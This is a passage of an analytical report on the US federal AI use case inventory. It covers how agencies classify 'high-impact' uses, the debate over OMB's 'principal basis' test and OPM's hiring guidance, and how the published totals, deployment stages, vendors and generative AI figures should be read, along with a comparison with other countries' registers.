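OMB's list includes determinations related to recidivism, so the classification depends on whether the score is a principal basis for a decision. Two offices could reasonably give different answers if they use the scores for different purposes, because the label applies to the use, not the product. Unexpectedly, the Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, chose the lower label, while the Office of Justice Programs, which mainly funds programs and research, chose the higher one. Because of its label, the bureau also did not have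 to report on testing or appeals for its own use of the scores.

Much can change while a use stays in the risky category, as Hurricane Score shows. ICE introduced the tool in February 2019 to rate noncitizens living in the community during their immigration cases. It scored them from one to five, with higher scores for people it predicted were more likely to abscond.

In its 2024 entry, ICE named false positives and bias as risks and said it addressed them through error analysis and monitoring. It listed country of origin among the demographic features and reported an established process for contesting an outcome. In the 2025 entry, ICE named only false positives as a risk and dropped country of origin from the demographic features. It called the score "one of many factors" in managing a case and said the law ruled out an appeal. ICE explained none of these changes, so a reader can't tell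 whether it had changed the model or only the description.

ICE retired the tool in the July 2026 update. Wirtschafter guessed in comments to FedScoop that it had not helped the agency as intended. The timing also fits a decision not to complete the safeguards, but the inventory does not confirm either explanation.

### Is the test too narrow?

The case for a narrow test is that safeguards take staff time, so agencies should focus them on risky uses. In M-25-21, OMB calls for practices "proportionate to the anticipated risk" and wants to reduce unnecessary burdens. A test that covered every tool involved in a decision could require an impact assessment and an appeal process for a chatbot that summarizes a case file. Many agencies already report that they lack the money and skilled staff for AI governance.

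Critics argue that "principal basis" leaves out important tools. Wirtschafter called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. High-impact AI often informs a human decision, and it can be very hard to tell whether it is the principal basis. Friedler thinks it is much easier to tell whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

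Tools that sort cases are the critics' best evidence. Almost half of those Das and colleagues identified were high-impact. With the rest, a person makes each final decision, but the AI affects which cases get a quick answer and which get close scrutiny. Homeland Security's ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants, raises a similar problem. The department determined that ELITE was not high-impact because it outputs only address data. Those addresses can still determine where officers go, even though they don't justify an arrest.

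The critics have a good point about the test, but it also applies to the Biden administration's definitions, so going back to those would not solve the problem. Restoring the broader presumption and the Chief AI Officer's personal sign-off would do more, because an agency would have to examine an influential tool before exempting it. The argument about burdens does not excuse unexplained downgrades either. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, told FedScoop that every downgrade should come with a written justification. Writing a few sentences about the particular use would take far less work than the safeguards.

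The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has since endorsed a narrow reading of "high-impact" for hiring. In a memo of August 27, 2026, it advised agencies that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants and review files before an offer is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening. OPM reasons that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

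Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the advice on evaluating job applicants. He said AI summaries and recommendations could strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to any of the minimum safeguards.

OPM's condition is demanding if officials meet it, but the inventory offers little way to check whether they do. The 2025 questionnaire omits the earlier question about whether AI can act without direct human involvement, and agencies have to report on operator training only for high-impact uses. ICE labelled its own AI résumé screener, which used GPT-4 to score candidates, as high-impact before retiring it in July. Under OPM's reading, an agency with a similar tool could classify it as not high-impact and report nothing about testing, training or appeals.

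## Reading the published figures

Most published claims about the growth of federal AI use rest on four totals from OMB's consolidated files:

| Reporting year | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 |
| 2024, first release | 1,757 |
| 2024, later version | 2,133 |
| 2025 | 3,611 |

GovExec reported that the number of AI uses rose by 105% from 2024 to 2025, while Brookings put the increase at 69%. The figures differ because they start from different totals for 2024. GovExec used OMB's first release, from December 17, 2024, which covered only 37 agencies. That release did not yet include the Justice and Transportation departments, and OMB promised to add late submissions as they came in. The Justice Department's *AI Inventory* for that year has 241 entries, so it probably accounts for most of the 376 uses that OMB added later. The 69% figure is better because it is based on the full files for both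 years.

NASA alone makes a large difference to that figure. It listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much. The agency had started to list research projects that it previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the calculation is:

(3,611 − 425) ÷ (2,133 − 18) = 3,186 ÷ 2,115 ≈ 1.51

That is an increase of about 51%, some of which must also come from better reporting. The Energy Department's total rose by 330% to 340 entries. Its inventory had also jumped in 2023, which the department attributed to clearer rules on research, and then shrank in 2024. Homeland Security's inspector general found in February 2025 that the department had at first left out 66 uses, including a facial recognition system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Nine agencies reported uses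 for the first time in 2025.

One change, however, tended to lower the 2025 total of 3,611. In 2024, agencies reported common commercial uses as individual entries, but in 2025 they could report them collectively in a list that the total excludes. The totals alone can't show how much agencies' use of AI grew.

### 41 agencies or 56?

GovExec counts 56 agencies in the 2025 round and Brookings counts 41, likely because some agencies had only routine commercial uses to report. For example, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists 11 common tasks for which the agency uses commercial products and states that the agency found no other uses.

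The numbers fit this explanation. Das and colleagues found 45 agencies in OMB's separate file of commercial uses. If 56 is the number of agencies in at least one of the two files, then 30 appear in both, 11 only in the main file and 15 only in the commercial one.

### How many of the uses are in operation

Fewer than a third of the entries describe AI that an agency has fully deployed. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register rebuilt from OMB's file, counts 1,479 entries in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. The remaining 338 entries have no clear stage.

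Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 1,818 uses "deployed or piloted". Subtracting the pre-deployment and retired entries from 3,611 leaves exactly that number, so it seems to include the 338 entries with no stage. Agencies marked 1,480 uses as deployed or in a pilot.

The total number of entries can be misleading, as VA's inventory shows. It grew 62%, from 227 entries to 367, but the number of uses in operation rose only from 130 to 138, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). The other entries for 2025 were 136 uses in pre-deployment, 21 pilots and 72 retired uses. A Federal Times headline, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026), wrongly described all 367 as operating. GovExec made a similar mistake when it called all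 447 entries from Health and Human Services "active".

Many planned uses never reach operation. Das and colleagues compared the stage of the same uses in 2024 and 2025, for the entries they could match:

| Stage in 2024 | Matched uses | Pre-deployment in 2025 | Pilot | Deployed | Retired | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 543 | 269 | 51 | 75 | 128 | 20 |
| Pilot | 171 | 21 | 62 | 51 | 29 | 8 |
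| Deployed | 584 | 16 | 5 | 450 | 80 | 33 |

Agencies deployed only 75 of the 543 uses in pre-deployment and retired 128. The true number deployed may be somewhat higher, because a project renamed at launch could easily have gone unmatched. But half of the uses were still in pre-deployment a year later, so the 1,479 pre-deployment entries in the 2025 file are not a reliable count of AI that agencies are about to deploy.

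Entries also vary widely in scale. MeriTalk reported that VA GPT, a chatbot open to all VA employees, has more than 95,000 users. It counts as one entry, and so does a small research project. Justice combined entries in 2024 when several of its offices used the same commercial tool for the same purpose. Another department could have listed each office's use separately and ended up with a longer inventory for the same amount of AI.

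### What agencies use AI for

Science is the largest subject in the 2025 file, with 758 entries. Administrative functions come next with 424, followed by information technology with 394, law enforcement with 285, and health and medicine with 272. Science leads because of NASA, as FedScoop noted. Agencies left the subject blank in many entries, and OMB had changed the categories since 2024, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

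Comparisons within a single agency are more informative. Brookings calculated how much of each inventory goes to the work the agency is best known for:

| Agency | Entries in 2025 | Subject | Entries on that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 314 | Law enforcement | 170 (54%) |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | Service delivery and benefits | 17 (52%) |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | Health and medicine | 166 (45%) |
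| Homeland Security | 238 | Law enforcement | 86 (36%) |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | Health and medicine | 89 (20%) |

Since 2017, the Department of Veterans Affairs has used a model called REACH VET to identify the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk of suicide so that staff can focus prevention efforts on them. In 2025, the department released a version that includes more risk factors, such as military sexual trauma. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest inventory of any agency, but much of it has little to do with medicine. For instance, its Administration for Children and Families uses two tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs.

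The Social Security Administration's Quick Disability Determinations model identifies disability claims that are very likely to succeed and have readily available medical evidence, so that staff can approve them quickly. Two other models flag decisions with a high likelihood of error for closer review.

**Law enforcement and immigration.** The Justice Department's entries include machine learning tools that help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. At Homeland Security, ICE uses three facial recognition services so that investigators spend less time searching for images online by hand. ICE nearly doubled its entries in a year, to 51. These and the 83 entries from Customs and Border Protection make up more than half of Homeland Security's inventory.

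The Department of Energy's laboratories do a great deal of scientific computing, but they also list ordinary office tools in the inventory, such as the document search tool at Los Alamos for which the department waived an independent review.

Only 79 entries in the file have transportation as their subject. Departments other than Transportation also use AI on travelers. For example, Homeland Security's Transportation Security Administration uses facial recognition to check passengers' identity in its PreCheck Touchless Identity Solution. The agency expects this to speed up security checks without making them less safe.

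Agencies most often justify their AI uses by efficiency. Das and colleagues searched 2,821 descriptions of expected benefits for groups of keywords, and 45% mentioned saving time, money or effort. About 6% mentioned safety or security, and only 13 descriptions, or 0.5%, mentioned equity or fairness. A keyword search will miss some descriptions that use other words, but word choice alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

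Some entries estimate how much time a tool saves. VA uses a tool to fill in parts of the memoranda that claims processors write about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. According to the department, Oliverio reported, the tool has helped with more than 181,000 forms and saved an estimated 54,581 hours. That is about 18 minutes per form, which is plausible, but VA is estimating the value of its own tool.

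### Large agencies and outside developers

Health and Human Services, NASA, VA, Energy and Justice together have 1,893 entries, or 52% of the 2025 file. Brookings found that the 13 agencies with more than 15,000 employees increased their share of all entries from 69% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. They averaged 211 entries each, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Large agencies have more work that AI could do, and Brookings suggests that they may also have more money and staff for experiments. NASA's change in reporting also explains part of the increase in their share.

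It is harder to tell who builds the AI, because more than half of the entries leave that question blank. Most of these blanks are allowed, since agencies must answer only for pilots and deployed uses. Das and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the entries requiring an answer were blank. Agencies had developed 34% of these uses in-house, obtained 37% from contractors or vendors, and used a combination of the two for 26%. Outside companies therefore had a part in about 63%, the same share that Brookings found among the roughly 1,600 entries with an answer.

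The share with outside involvement is higher for deployed uses, at 72%. In-house and contracted work are about equal among uses that agencies have not yet deployed. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own AI, or that they may be able to make prototypes but need vendors to put them into operation.

The change over time doesn't settle the question. Das and colleagues found that, among the same 425 uses with answers in both years, the share with some in-house development rose from 60% to 77%. The history of who built a system shouldn't change that much in a year. OMB had reworded the answer options, which probably explains much of the increase.

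### Generative AI and commercial products

GAO found that entries for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at 11 agencies. Total entries at those agencies rose from 571 to 1,110, so the generative share grew from about 6% to 25%.

No consistent government-wide series extends those figures, because agencies described their techniques in their own words in 2023, did not have to name them in 2024, and chose from a fixed list in 2025. In the 2025 file, generative AI accounts for 58% of information technology entries and a similar share of human resources entries, according to Das and colleagues. Older kinds of machine learning still dominate in science, with 70% of entries.

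GovExec found 102 entries that use a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that mention Anthropic's Claude. The Claude entries may have soon become outdated, because the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

These counts leave out much everyday use, which agencies report in the separate commercial file. In that file, 37 of the 45 agencies named Copilot. FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

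The commercial file also appears to show very fast growth. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports rose from 39% in 2024 to 87% in 2025. Das and colleagues point out that the new format probably contributed to the rise, because an agency could now answer "yes" once for all its offices instead of completing an entry for each use.

The form for these common uses has room for slightly more than the yes-or-no answers that OMB's instructions require. A 2025 list from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, for example, has columns for the product's name and the approximate number of licenses or users. The International Trade Commission lists Microsoft 365 Copilot for nine of its 11 tasks, each with "1-100" licenses or users. The same people may be counted in more than one row, so adding up the rows would not give the number of users.

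The lists aren't always easy to find either. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* puts them in a separate spreadsheet. The Department of Transportation's list is in the federal data catalog as the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, so a search for "AI" could miss it.

Collective reporting omits most of what makes an individual entry useful. Readers can't tell which offices use a product, what data they put into it, whether that includes personal information, or what happens to the results. This matters little for scheduling meetings but more for a general chatbot, which the same employee can use to polish an email and to summarize someone's medical record. A row that lists only "drafting documents" would not show the medical use. In January 2026, VA's inspector general called the use of generative AI chat tools in clinical care "a potential patient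 safety risk" and warned that VA's health system had no formal way to track such risks.

Requiring separate entries for high-impact uses helps only if the agency knows how its staff use the product. OMB could add two questions to the short form, one about personal information and one about the kinds of work the product supports, without asking for hundreds of near-identical entries.

### Comparison with other countries

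The US inventory is unusual because it is compulsory. In a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three had mandatory lists of uses. Another ten had lists that agencies could contribute to voluntarily. Das and Guha (2026) cite these figures in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, which examines 17 registers and similar instruments covering 72 countries.

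Das and Guha sorted the registers' questions into 23 subjects. The US inventory covers 21 of them, more than any other register, while Singapore's covers eight and Argentina's five. Only the US asks whether people can appeal. Besides the US, only the Netherlands asks about risks and only France asks about outside evaluation.

France and the Netherlands ask for the legal basis of an AI use, but the US does not. This omission is significant because people who want to challenge a decision need to know what authority the agency relied on. Some registers also include a direct question about whether a person reviews the AI's output or makes the final decision. OMB dropped its closest equivalent question in 2025.

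On average, US agencies filled in 55% of the available fields, the lowest rate of any register in the comparison. Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore all reached 100%, although a short form is far easier to complete. The public can still learn more from a long questionnaire with gaps than from a complete short one, but the US gaps are often in the fields that make its inventory distinctive.

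The clearest case is appeals, where AI Analytics found an established process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses and no answer for 317. It described results like these as silence from "roughly seven in ten agencies", but that is the share of uses, not agencies. The figure also overstates the failure to report, because agencies had to answer only for deployed uses. The figures from Das and colleagues imply that there were about 227 of those. Even if the other 218 or so all lacked an answer, so did about 99 deployed uses.

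Comparing the sizes of national registers is even less reliable than comparing US totals from year to year. The US inventory has 3,611 records, of which 1,040 are deployed uses. The Dutch register has 1,507 records, and 91% of those with a known stage are in operation. If that share holds for the whole register, the Netherlands lists about 1,370 operational systems, more than the US. This doesn't mean that the Dutch government uses more AI, since countrywide registers can include local authorities and the US inventory covers only federal agencies.
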